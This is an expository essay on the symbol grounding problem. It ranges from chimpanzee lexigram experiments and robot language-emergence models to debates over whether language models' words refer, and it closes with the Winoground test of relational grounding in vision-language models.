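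A second experiment tested relations between lexigrams more directly. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980), in *Reference*, taught Sherman, Austin and a third chimpanzee, Lana, to label three edible items "food" and three inedible ones "tool". The training used the objects first, then photographs of them, then their lexigrams. In the test, the chimpanzees saw only the lexigrams of other items and had to label each one "food" or "tool". Only the first attempt at each item counted, so they could not learn the answers during the test. Sherman and Austin sorted many items correctly, but Lana failed, although she had used lexigrams for years, often in strings that looked like sentences. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded that apes can imitate human use of symbols without understanding that the symbols represent anything.

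In *"Representation" in the Chimpanzee* (1982), the psychologist Robert Epstein thought ordinary conditioning was a simpler explanation. For example, the lexigram for an orange might produce some of the same reactions as a real orange, and the chimpanzee might have learned to label those reactions "food". Sherman and Austin would then not need to grasp how lexigrams relate to each other. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why Lana failed, because she too had seen lexigrams paired with foods many times.

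Even on Deacon's reading, the chimpanzees did much less than the robot would have to do. They learned that "orange" goes with "food", which doesn't require distinguishing two arrangements of the same words. Regular word order would not prove that they could make that distinction. Nim, a chimpanzee who learned signs, tended to put some of them, such as "more", in a fixed position, which looked like grammar until videotapes showed that his teachers had prompted most of what he signed. Shared labels can also be useful without being combined. *Linguistically Mediated Tool Use and Exchange by Chimpanzees* (Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen, 1978) describes an earlier experiment in which two chimpanzees used lexigrams to ask each other for the tools they needed to get food. One label was enough for the partner to pick the right tool out of six.

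The same evidence also makes the first sub-problem look harder than Cangelosi's verdict suggests. Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues described Lana's failure as a failure to understand reference, the link between a word and a thing, rather than grammar. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, in *In the Beginning Was the "Name"*, thinks referring with names may be more fundamental than making sentences, and doubts that grammar would have developed without it. If he is right, a robot that produces "cup" whenever it sees a cup may not be naming cups yet, and some of the progress on the first sub-problem is progress on something simpler than naming.

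### Guessing words from silent films

Gillette and colleagues (1999), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, measured how much a person can learn about a word just by seeing the situations in which people use it. They filmed mothers playing with their small children, removed the sound, and put a beep wherever the mother had said a particular word. Adults watched six clips for each of the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers had used most often, and guessed the word.

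By the last clip, the adults guessed about 45% of the nouns but only about 15% of the verbs. Verbs for things nobody can see, such as "think" and "know", were especially hard. The adults already knew all these words, so the difficulty came from how little the scenes revealed. How easily people can picture a word's meaning explained the results better than whether it was a noun or a verb.

In a second experiment, other groups of adults had to guess the verbs from different kinds of information:

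| What the adults received | Verbs guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Silent scenes only | about 8% |
| Sentences with the verb missing and nonsense words for the nouns | about 52% |
| Sentences with the verb missing but the real nouns | about 75% |
| Scenes and sentences together | about 90% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the grammar alone was far more helpful than the scenes, even though these adults did not know what anyone was talking about. An earlier example from Lila Gleitman, one of the researchers, shows why this might be. Whenever a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit also flees from the fox, so "chase" and "flee" fit the same scenes. A listener who hears the rabbit named first, as the one doing something, has reason to choose "flee".

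This is strong evidence that learning labels from scenes soon reaches its limits, as Cangelosi's argument requires. But it also undermines his division of the problem. If people need sentences to learn what "flee" refers to, then relations among words help to connect single words to the world, and nobody can finish the first sub-problem before starting on the second. The adults also already knew English grammar, so the experiment shows how useful that knowledge is but not how a child or a robot could acquire it.

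### What robots worked out and what their designers supplied

In the 2009 newsletter, Cangelosi wrote that most models of how grammar is learned or evolves assume that the agents already have grammatical categories. By 2011 he had softened this claim. He wrote that most models had addressed relations among symbols "only loosely", that a very few, including his own 2001 model, had something that partly resembled grammar, and that others still built the categories in.

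The mushroom foragers in that model are much like the ones he simulated with Harnad, but each call has two parts, because the forager's neural network has two groups of output units for calling. In some populations, one part came to depend on the action to take, such as approaching or avoiding, and the other on the kind of mushroom, so the call resembles a verb followed by a noun. But each call concerns a single mushroom, so the foragers never had to indicate which of two things was acting on the other.

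*The Emergence of Compositional Structures in Perceptually Grounded Language Games* (Vogt, 2005) goes further. It simulates robots that play guessing games about coloured shapes, with each generation learning from the one before. At first the robots may have one unanalysed word for a red square and another for a red circle. If the two words share a syllable by chance, a learner can guess that the syllable means "red" and use it for other red things. New learners hear names for only some of the objects, so an unanalysed word they never hear dies out, but they can rebuild a word made of reusable parts from other words. Over the generations, the language therefore developed separate parts for colour and shape, though nobody had told the robots which parts to use.

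Vogt's robots are a counter-example to the claim that designers always supply the structure. Vogt gave them a procedure for finding shared parts, but they found the parts themselves. However, their word combinations mean only that one object has two properties. "Red square" and "square red" describe the same thing, so the language doesn't need roles.

Steels's experiments on grammar do involve roles. His agents watch simple events, such as a puppet sliding a block to another puppet, and describe them to each other. Before speaking, an agent interprets its own sentence as a listener would. If the sentence doesn't make clear who did what to whom, the agent adds a marker to one of the words. Other agents adopt the marker and extend it to similar roles in other events, so markers similar to Latin case endings can spread through the population. Peter Dominey, who also replied to Cangelosi, had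 worked with Jean-David Boucher on a system that learned from people's descriptions of filmed events to match the word order of active and passive sentences to the participants in the event.

| Model | What the agents worked out | What the designers supplied | Does it need roles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cangelosi, 2001 | Calls with one part for the action and one for the object | Two groups of units for calling | No |
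| Vogt, 2005 | Separate words for colour and shape | A procedure for finding shared parts | No |
| Steels's grammar experiments | Markers that show who did what to whom | Methods for recognising events and their participants, and for building grammar | Yes |
| Dominey and Boucher, 2005 | How word order matches the participants | Methods for recognising events and their participants, and sentences from people | Yes |

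The last column shows where Cangelosi's criticism is correct. The two models that could in principle distinguish "the cup pushes the ball" from "the ball pushes the cup" started with events already divided into participants. Dominey and Boucher's software, for example, treated whichever object was moving faster at the moment of contact as the one that acted. The agents had to learn how to express a distinction that a programmer had already built in.

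Still, "not really been solved at all" is too strong. Learning to mark roles is a large part of getting from labels to sentences, and Steels's agents invented the markers themselves. Cangelosi's demand for autonomy is also hard to apply, because every learner starts with something. He himself noted that infants have strong biases that help them learn language, and asked whether the problem might be just a matter of finding those biases and giving them to robots. He also did not distinguish creating a grammar from learning one. Children mostly learn theirs from people who already speak it, so a robot that learns from human sentences is doing what children do.

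### The replies of 2010 and 2011

In 2010 the newsletter printed replies from Harnad, Steels, Sloman, Müller and others. A larger set followed in *Research Commentaries on Cangelosi's "Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem"* (Harnad, Steels and colleagues, 2011), which had 15 commentators besides Cangelosi. They included Greco, who had worked with Cangelosi on grounding transfer, and Belpaeme, who had worked with Steels on colours.

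Harnad (2010), in *Symbol Grounding Problem*, describes a toy robot with two symbols, "go" and "stop". It goes until it bumps into something, and then it stops. Its symbols are connected with its world without an outside interpreter, so by a careless definition the robot is grounded. Harnad considered systems this small trivial and repeated his demand for a machine that could pass a Turing test.

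This counts against Cangelosi's verdict on the first and third sub-problems, because the robots of 2011 had small vocabularies in simple surroundings, but it doesn't weaken his argument about the second. A robot with a thousand names is much less trivial than Harnad's, but if it has only names, it will confuse the cup on the ball with the ball on the cup, as a robot with three labels does. A machine would need all three abilities to pass a Turing test, and Cangelosi's division still helps identify which of them a failing machine lacks.

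Steels explained in his 2008 chapter that he said little about relations among symbols because everyone in the debate over the Chinese room, including Searle, already accepted that computers can process symbols by rules. He concentrated instead on what Searle said computers could not do. This is a good reason in a reply to Searle, but it does not answer Cangelosi's point, because the rules in the room came from a programmer and had nothing to do with how things in the world were arranged. Steels's grammar experiments are a better answer to that point than his chapter is.

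The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman rejected the question in a reply titled "Symbol Grounding Is Not a Serious Problem. Theory Tethering Is". In *Getting Meaning off the Ground*, a set of slides first presented in 2002, he called symbol grounding a revival of concept empiricism, the view that all concepts come from experience, which he thinks Kant refuted. He holds that a symbol can get much of its meaning from its place in a theory, and that experience ties the theory to the world only at some points. He would therefore deny that an agent must first collect labels and then connect them. The verb-guessing experiment gives some support to this objection to the order of Cangelosi's sub-problems, but the objection does not support the view that labels are enough.

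Müller's "easy" problem, reproducing what meaning does, can keep the debate practical. People respond differently to "put the cup on the ball" and "put the ball on the cup". A robot that does the same thing in both cases has failed to reproduce part of the words' effect, however we define "symbol".

Cangelosi asked his colleagues what kind of robot experiment would be a real breakthrough, and whether the change from labels to symbols is gradual or sudden. One experiment could address both questions. Researchers would teach a robot the names of many objects and show it some of them stacked in pairs, with a sentence for each pair, without telling it that "on" has two roles. They would withhold every pair containing certain objects, and test the robot on those pairs in both orders at regular stages of its training. A robot that learned each pair separately would keep failing on the withheld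 pairs, while one that discovered the roles would begin to get both orders right. The researchers could then see whether it did so for all the objects at once or for a few at a time.

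## What relations among symbols can fix on their own

A text-only language model is the opposite of Cangelosi's robot, which has labels but no relations among them. Given "the cup is on the ball", the model can infer that the ball is under the cup, although it has never seen a cup or a ball. Grammar, definitions and habits of use connect each of its words to thousands of others, but nothing connects any of them directly to a thing. A rich enough network of these connections might determine by itself what the words stand for, depending on how much freedom an interpreter has in assigning things to words.

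### Moving three names along

In the family reading of the toy machine's symbols, K, L and M stand for Ada, Ben and Cleo, and # means "is a parent of". Suppose we move each name one person along, so that K stands for Ben, L for Cleo and M for Ada. "L # M" now means that Cleo is a parent of Ada, which is false. We can repair this by changing # so that it holds for exactly the pairs we get by moving each parent and child one person along. We change % in the same way.

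| | Family reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| K | Ada | Ben |
| L | Ben | Cleo |
| M | Cleo | Ada |
| # holds from | Ada to Ben, Ben to Cleo | Ben to Cleo, Cleo to Ada |
| % holds from | Ada to Cleo | Ben to Ada |

"K # L", "L # M" and "K % M" are true on both readings, and "M # K" is false on both. The same goes for every other sentence. To prove it, write s(x) for the person one along from x:

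1. On the shifted reading, a name that stood for x stands for s(x), and # holds from s(x) to s(y) exactly when x is a parent of y.
2. Any two names joined by # therefore make a true sentence on the shifted reading exactly when they do on the family reading. The same reasoning covers %.
3. Whether a sentence with "not", "and" or "or" is true depends only on whether its parts are true, so these sentences also keep their truth values.
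4. If some person x meets a condition on the family reading, s(x) meets it on the shifted reading, and the reverse holds because s reaches everyone exactly once. Sentences with "someone" and "everyone" therefore keep their truth values too.

The proof works for any number of objects, any relations and any one-to-one rearrangement. More text doesn't help, because the proof covers every sentence the language can form.

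Hilary Putnam made this argument famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He redefined "cat" and "mat" so that they refer to cherries and trees in the actual world, yet "A cat is on a mat" is still true in exactly the same possible situations as before. The mathematician Max Newman had made a related point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure, so if we knew only the world's structure, we would know only how many things there are.

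### Relations that exist before anyone names them

The shifted reading needs a relation that holds from Ben to Cleo and from Cleo to Ada, and that can be described only by listing those pairs. Parenthood, by contrast, exists in the family whatever anyone calls it. Suppose a robot can detect parenthood, and that this ties # to parenthood alone. The shifted reading then fails. L is the only token that appears on both sides of #, and Ben is the only person who is both a parent and a child, so L must be Ben. Then K is Ada and M is Cleo. The robot has worked out who all three names refer to without an example of any name paired with a person.

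This works because the network has no symmetry, meaning no way to rearrange its tokens that leaves the pattern of relations unchanged. Suppose two different assignments of tokens to people both fitted. If we went from each token to its person on one assignment, and then from that person back to a token on the other, we would rearrange the tokens without changing the pattern, so the network would have a symmetry. A network without symmetries therefore fits a world with fixed relations in at most one way. If Ada had two children and no grandchildren, the tokens for the children could change places, and we could not tell from # alone which token stood for which child.

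Putnam expected someone to answer that a causal connection ties # to parenthood. He called this answer "just more theory", because an interpreter could reinterpret the words "causal connection" too. The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1984 that the connection has to exist, but nobody has to state it. Lewis is right about the robot, because its detector will go on responding to parents however someone reinterprets its manual. But the detector is outside the network of symbols, and the network can fix almost nothing until something outside it ties down its relations, after which it can fix a great deal.

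### Four words and four pictures

Similarity relations can help fix what words refer to, just as parenthood relations can. Suppose a linguist has texts in an unknown language containing the words "dax", "fep", "mib" and "zot", and photographs of a dog, a cat, a horse and a boat. She measures, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much each pair of words differs in use and how much each pair of photographs differs in appearance.

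| Words | Distance in use | Pictures | Distance in looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| dax, fep | 2 | dog, cat | 2 |
| dax, mib | 3 | dog, horse | 3 |
| fep, mib | 4 | cat, horse | 4 |
| mib, zot | 7 | horse, boat | 7 |
| dax, zot | 8 | dog, boat | 8 |
| fep, zot | 9 | cat, boat | 9 |

There are 24 ways to pair the words with the pictures. The two closest pairs of words both include "dax", and the two closest pairs of pictures both include the dog, so "dax" goes with the dog. "Fep" is then the cat, "mib" the horse and "zot" the boat. All six distances match under this pairing, while at least four are wrong under each of the other 23.

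The method fails if the cat and the dog are equally far from the horse and equally far from the boat, because swapping them then changes none of the distances. Noisy measurements can also make it fail. Suppose the distance between "dax" and "mib" is measured as 5 and the distance between "fep" and "mib" as 3. The correct pairing is then off by 2 on one distance and by 1 on another, so its squared errors add up to 5. The wrong pairing, which calls the cat "dax" and the dog "fep", is off by 1 on three distances, so its squared errors add up to 3 and the linguist would choose it.

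She also assumed that words people use in similar ways stand for things that look alike. That is often true, but it is a fact about people and the world that she could not have learned from the texts alone.

### McCarthy's codebreaking reply

John McCarthy used a similar idea against Searle in the letter to *Scientific American* that compared the man in the room to an interpreter program. He was replying to *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990). As McCarthy reported it, Searle held that the man could read the Chinese conversation as a chess game or a stock market prediction. McCarthy said this was testable and false. He challenged anyone to turn a full page of conversation from a Chinese novel into a stock market prediction by giving the written characters new meanings.

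Suppose someone decides that the character for "dog" means IBM, and finds meanings for the other characters that make the first sentence sensible. The same characters then appear in different combinations, and soon no sensible choice of meanings is left. Codebreakers run into the same problem after a few bad guesses. McCarthy wrote that a simple cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, usually has only one solution once the message is longer than about 20 letters.

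Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised a calculation that gives a similar figure. There are 26! ways to scramble the alphabet, or about 2⁸⁸, so identifying the key takes about 88 bits. A letter of English could carry 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely and independent, but it carries only about 1.5 because spelling and grammar make it partly predictable. Each letter of the coded message therefore supplies about 3.2 bits of evidence about the key. After 88 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters, only one key should still produce readable English.

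This is a good reply to the claim that the symbols could mean anything. The toy machine's three tokens allow both a family reading and a company reading only because there is so little text to fit. The permutation argument does provide other readings for a text of any length, but McCarthy thought that no compact set of rules would describe an arbitrary reading. The list of pairs that was short for the shifted family would be enormous for a shifted novel.

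The reply is less effective against Harnad, who had already pointed out that codebreakers rely on a first language and on experience of the world. Shannon's calculation works only for a solver who can recognise English. The codebreaker is in the position of the linguist, who already has the pictures, while a learner with only the dictionary has nothing to match the words to.

### Matching concepts by structure alone

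In 2002, the psychologists Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky wrote ABSURDIST, a program that matches the concepts in two systems using only the distances between concepts within each system. It has a unit for every possible match. Two matches strengthen each other if the distance between their concepts is similar in both systems, and weaken each other if they give one concept two partners. In simulations with small artificial systems, the distances were enough to find correct translations. Combining them with a little outside information about which concepts matched helped far more than the effect of each alone would suggest.

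Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested the idea on real data. They built one system from how often words occur together in 840 billion tokens of web text, and the other from how often objects appear together in about nine million photographs. They scored each way of pairing the two systems by how well the distances in one correlated with those in the other. Then they measured how strongly these scores correlated with the number of correct matches. A correlation of 1 here would mean that pairings with better scores always had more correct matches.

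| Number of concepts | Possible pairings | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 0.16 |
| 30 | about 10³² | 0.67 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 0.96 |
| 300 | about 10⁶¹⁴ | 0.98 |

Adding concepts makes the right pairing easier to recognise, because each concept has more neighbours to set it apart, whereas with labelled examples it means more work for the teacher. Errors also tend to be between similar concepts, since confusing a pear with an apple lowers the score much less than confusing it with a violin. With only ten concepts, many wrong pairings score higher than the right one, as in the linguist's noisy example. Sets of words that children learn early were easier to align than random sets of the same size, which may be one reason small vocabularies are learnable.

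Roads and Love knew the correct pairings in advance, and they left open how a learner could find them among so many possibilities. People or machines had also labelled the objects in the photographs, though a further test with a network that worked from pixels gave fairly good results.

### Searching for the match

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) carried out the search using the linguist's method with better measurements. They took networks trained on images and networks trained on text, and averaged each network's codes for a category, such as all its codes for pictures of cats. For each way of pairing image categories with words, they added up the squared differences between the image distances and the text distances, and kept the pairing with the smallest total.

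With ten categories, a computer can try all 3.6 million pairings. The best results came from DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without captions or labels. It reached 80% correct on one set of pictures and 100% on another, where guessing would give 10%. Three faster methods usually came close to the best total without reaching it, and they got only 18.5% to 38% right.

Schnaus and colleagues got good results for many sets of fewer than 40 categories, but they had used the correct pairs to pick sets that the two networks arranged alike. Even then, accuracy fell as the sets grew. For 100 categories, they could no longer be sure of finding the best total. They expect abstract concepts such as "freedom of speech" to be hard to match because these appear in text but rarely in pictures.

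In these tests, people had also sorted the pictures into categories before the matching began. In the fairest test of learning without a teacher, a program sorted them instead. The best accuracy on ten categories was then 51.1%, which is far above chance but too low for a usable vocabulary.

Matching text to text works much better. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, and lists from different models can't be compared directly. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between such models without showing it both models' lists for the same passage. It learned to produce lists that a second network could not distinguish from genuine ones, to preserve the distances between lists, and to recover the original list when translating back. For the best pairs of models, every translated list was closest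 to the right passage's list out of 8,192 candidates.

The translator had learned from questions and Wikipedia passages, and its accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the models. With CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72%. Training was so unstable that Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Because the translator converts one code for text into another, even a perfect translation would not establish what the text is about.

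### How alike pictures and text really are

These experiments draw on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If so, a strong enough text-only model would arrange its concepts almost as a vision network does, and matching the two by structure should get easier as networks grow.

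*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that the evidence for this is weaker than it looked. Huh and colleagues had taken 1,024 pictures with captions and measured how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions of pictures, a vision network finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap fell from 13.5% in the small collection to 0.8% in one of 15 million. Although 0.8% is still far above chance, the drop shows that the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but not on how items are arranged within them.

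It is not yet clear how far better models will close the gap. Koepke and colleagues found that the advantage of stronger language models levels off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it continues if the captions are clean and informative, though text and images still agree much less than two networks of the same kind do. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that a single caption is a poor record of a scene. In that study, a small sentence model seemed to match images better than every large language model, but after a correction for caption noise, it fell behind one family of them on a set of videos.

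We can therefore use structure to tell a cat from a boat, but not yet to reliably tell one kind of sparrow from another. Harnad's detectors are supposed to make such fine distinctions, like those between horses and mules or between edible and poisonous mushrooms.

### The octopus

A text-only model has no second system to match. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated its position with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

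The octopus can make small talk. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, a reply like "Cool idea, great job!" may be enough. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "sticks" refer to. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and they conclude that nobody can learn this relation from the expressions alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, on this view, more training on text could never lead to understanding.

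The octopus story has proved a poor prediction of how language models behave. They give sensible advice about bears because they have learned from a great deal of writing about bears, sticks and weapons, whereas the octopus had only two islanders' conversations. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world" and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

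The octopus story still works as an argument about reference. The octopus has a second system, its own experience of the sea, but matching by structure would not help it much. It might pair "bear" with "shark", since both are large, dangerous and best avoided. Such matching can be correct only if the two systems cover the same things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain deeply divided over whether language models understand what they write.

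### What models recover from text

Early studies looked for traces of the physical world inside language models. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' internal representations of colour words with a standard map of how people see colours. The two arrangements were significantly alike, more so for warm colours than for cool ones. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted a simple formula that turned a model's internal numbers for a place name into a latitude and longitude. The formula also worked well for places they had left out of the fitting.

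In both studies, the researchers supplied the link to the world. Gurnee and Tegmark needed real coordinates to fit their formula, and without them the model's numbers would not have been a map of anything in particular. Even if we know every distance between cities, we can draw the map but can't tell which way is north or whether we have drawn a mirror image.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick measured how much outside help a model needs in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They described small grid worlds in text, gave models a few examples of a word such as "left", and then tested them on related words the examples had not covered, such as "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, got several of the new words right. Its training had already related "left" to "right", so fixing the meaning of one helped to fix the meaning of the other.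 The experiment shows how far a few examples can help fix the meanings of related words, but the grids were text, so the model had no contact with real space.

Qihui Xu and colleagues tested what text leaves out in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025). They asked models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured properties such as how emotional a word is, and others measured how much people experience the thing through a sense such as sight or smell, or through actions with a part of the body such as the hands or feet. The models' ratings matched people's well on the scales unrelated to the senses or action, less well on the sensory scales, and least well on the action scales.

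Models also trained on images matched people's ratings more closely, especially on scales related to vision. This fits the idea that images supply something text lacks, although these models also differed from the others in size and training. The study tests only how models describe experience, and a model with perfect ratings would still have no means of finding a flower. But the pattern of errors shows which parts of experience text records poorly, such as how fingers hold a stem, which people rarely write down because their readers already know.

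### Whether a language model's words refer

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admitted that ChatGPT's abilities had surprised him, and he looked for the explanation in language itself. He suggested, among other things, that a large enough set of statements begins to resemble what it describes, much as an icon does. This is close to the idea behind matching by structure. He still thinks that ChatGPT lacks direct grounding through the senses and movement, and that its words therefore have no connection to their referents.

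*The Vector Grounding Problem* defends the opposite view. In the final version, published in February 2026, Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training has selected the state because it carries that information.

Mollo and Millière argue that text satisfies the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. A model's state for "uranium" depends on texts, which in turn depend on chemists who handled uranium. Most people's idea of uranium is just as indirect. In a later restatement of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière grant that a model's complete dependence on such chains sets it apart from living things.

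The second condition is harder to meet. Training on text prediction selects states that help with that task, so their function might be to track words rather than things. Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and accurate. If fine-tuning favours accurate answers about uranium, it also favours the internal states that produce them, because those states carry information about uranium. They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in some domains, such as board games, where a network trained only on lists of moves can develop states that track the positions of the pieces.

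The argument from fine-tuning has a gap because raters reward what they believe, so training might select states that track their opinions about uranium rather than uranium itself. Mollo and Millière can reply that these opinions are usually right because the raters have access to the facts, and that a state can have the function of tracking uranium even if it sometimes misrepresents uranium. This is plausible where someone checks the answers against the world, as when a program either works or doesn't, but less convincing where all the raters share a mistake. The problem of symmetry also returns with Othello. The game plays the same on a board reflected across its diagonal, so which of the two boards the network is tracking can't be determined from a list of moves.

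Readers of the 2026 restatement objected to the whole approach. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity does not change this. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also select because they guide successful behaviour. Stegemann's objection does not refute Mollo and Millière, who argue only for reference, not understanding. Kryszak's question is harder to dismiss. Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's state refers to temperature, but then reference would be a modest achievement.

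Cojocariu rejects their reliance on selection and holds that grounding belongs to organisms, which encounter a world that matters to them. On his view, language coordinates with this connection to the world but can't create it. He describes a real difference between a hungry animal and a chatbot, but makes grounding depend on much more than Harnad's criterion, the ability to pick things out.

Others look at public words instead of the model's internal states. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that words refer through their history in a community. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano still refers to him by using his name, and they suggest that a language model does too. Ostertag replies in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that a word's history does not in general explain why it refers to what it does, so this quick argument fails. *The Outputs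 of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that many expressions have several possible meanings, that only a speaker's intentions can select one, and that language models have no such intentions.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument doesn't solve Harnad's problem. It would mean that "Peano" in a model's output has a referent because of how other people have used the name, which is close to what Harnad called parasitic meaning.

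### Going round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem, rather than solve it or fail at it, by using text that people have already grounded. They represent the routes from a question to an answer as a diagram of arrows. A person can consult and interpret texts, and another arrow, representing experience, leads from the person to the world. The diagram has no arrow from the model to the world. The model's route runs from a prompt through the trained network to an output, which a person then interprets.

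For a given question, let P_human be the set of statements that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI ⊆ P_human

which means that everything in the answer is also in the person's set. If the sources support "snow is white" and "snow is cold", a model that answers "snow is white" is sound, though incomplete. If it adds "snow is salty", the addition is a hallucination. This definition compares the model with human sources and not with the world. If the sources are wrong, a sound answer can be false, and a lucky guess that no source supports counts as a hallucination even when it is true.

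The diagram by Floridi and colleagues shows clearly that the model depends on people, but it can't settle the dispute, because they left out an arrow from the model to the world. Mollo and Millière agree that the model is connected to the world only through people, but they think this is enough for reference.

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, replied in the same month. He agreed that language models lack grounding but preferred to say that they cheat by drawing on an enormous amount of text from people who are grounded. He also found the experience arrow too weak, because grounding requires not only receiving input from things but also acting on them and learning from mistakes.

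Harnad adds that a source doesn't have to be grounded to teach. A child who already knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a language model, just as she could from a printed dictionary. But the model can't learn "zebra" this way, since it has no grounded words to start from.

Harnad is right about what a text-only model can do. The model can't pick out a horse, so it fails his behavioural test, whatever its internal states refer to. Mollo and Millière have a reasonable case that some of those states are about horses, but their case concerns reference rather than ability. If every horse turned blue overnight, a person who looked into a field would notice, but the model would go on describing brown horses until it received text about the change.

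Harnad may still overestimate how much direct teaching such a model would need if engineers gave it senses. He thinks a learner must ground perhaps 1,000 words through trial and error before descriptions can supply the rest. That figure comes from dictionaries, where a definition helps only a learner who knows every word in it. Matching by structure doesn't have this requirement, because each link also limits what the neighbouring words can stand for. Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations and Patel and Pavlick's grids both suggest that a few links can help fix many others when the relations are already in place. At present, a few links would probably help most with broad categories, and the model would need many more examples to tell a horse from a mule.

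## Tests of whether machines ground relations as well as names

A vision-language model that recognises trees and shopping carts can usually pick the right caption for a picture of a tree in a shopping cart if the other captions are about something else. To test whether it has also grounded the word "in", a tester can show it two pictures, one of a tree in a shopping cart and one of a shopping cart in a tree, with two captions that use the same words in a different order. Both captions name the same objects, so the model has to use the relation between them to match each caption to its picture.

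### Two pictures and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 items of this kind. Four experts wrote pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, then searched a commercial photo library for a picture to match each caption. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and had used pairs of nearly identical sentences to show how much it takes to understand them.

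The model gives a number to each of the four possible pairings of a picture with a caption, and the item then yields three scores:

- **Text score:** the model passes if each picture gets a higher number with its own caption than with the other caption.
- **Image score:** the model passes if each caption gets a higher number with its own picture than with the other picture.
- **Group score:** the model passes if it passes both of the above.

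One of the items has the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Suppose a model gives these numbers:

| | Picture A: plants around a bulb | Picture B: plants inside a bulb |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.29 | 0.27 |

In each column, the model gives the correct caption the higher score, choosing the first for picture A (0.31 against 0.29) and the second for picture B (0.27 against 0.26), so it passes on text. Across the rows, it correctly matches the first caption with picture A, but it wrongly matches the second with picture A as well (0.29 against 0.27). It therefore fails on images, and so on the group score.

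A model that guesses has to choose correctly between two options twice to pass on text, so its chance is 25%, and the same holds for images. To pass on the group score, Delisle and Perona (2026) point out in *CompoSET*, a model must give both correct pairings higher numbers than both wrong ones. Four numbers can come in 24 orders, and four of those orders put the two correct pairings on top, so chance is 4/24, or 16.7%.

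People scored 89.5% on text, 88.5% on images and 85.5% on the group score. At least ten crowd workers judged each pairing of a picture and a caption without seeing the item's other picture or caption, and the pairing's score was the share of workers who accepted it. Thrush and colleagues suspected that people would have scored considerably higher if they had seen the whole item.

### What the early models missed

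In 2022 no model beat chance on the group score, and the best, VinVL, reached 14.5%. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions from the internet, got 30.75% on text, 10.5% on images and 8% on the group score. Only a large version of a model called ViLLA passed the lightbulb item, by a margin of 0.00013.

The models may have scored this far below chance because they preferred one picture regardless of the caption, rather than because they understood the captions backwards. In the worked example, picture A gets a higher number than picture B with either caption, perhaps because it is a clearer photograph of plants and a bulb. A model with strong preferences of this kind will nearly always fail on images, whereas a model that produced random numbers would sometimes pass by luck. Most of the models scored zero on the items whose two pictures came from the same photo series, and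 Thrush and colleagues took this to mean that these models always chose one picture over the other, whatever the caption.

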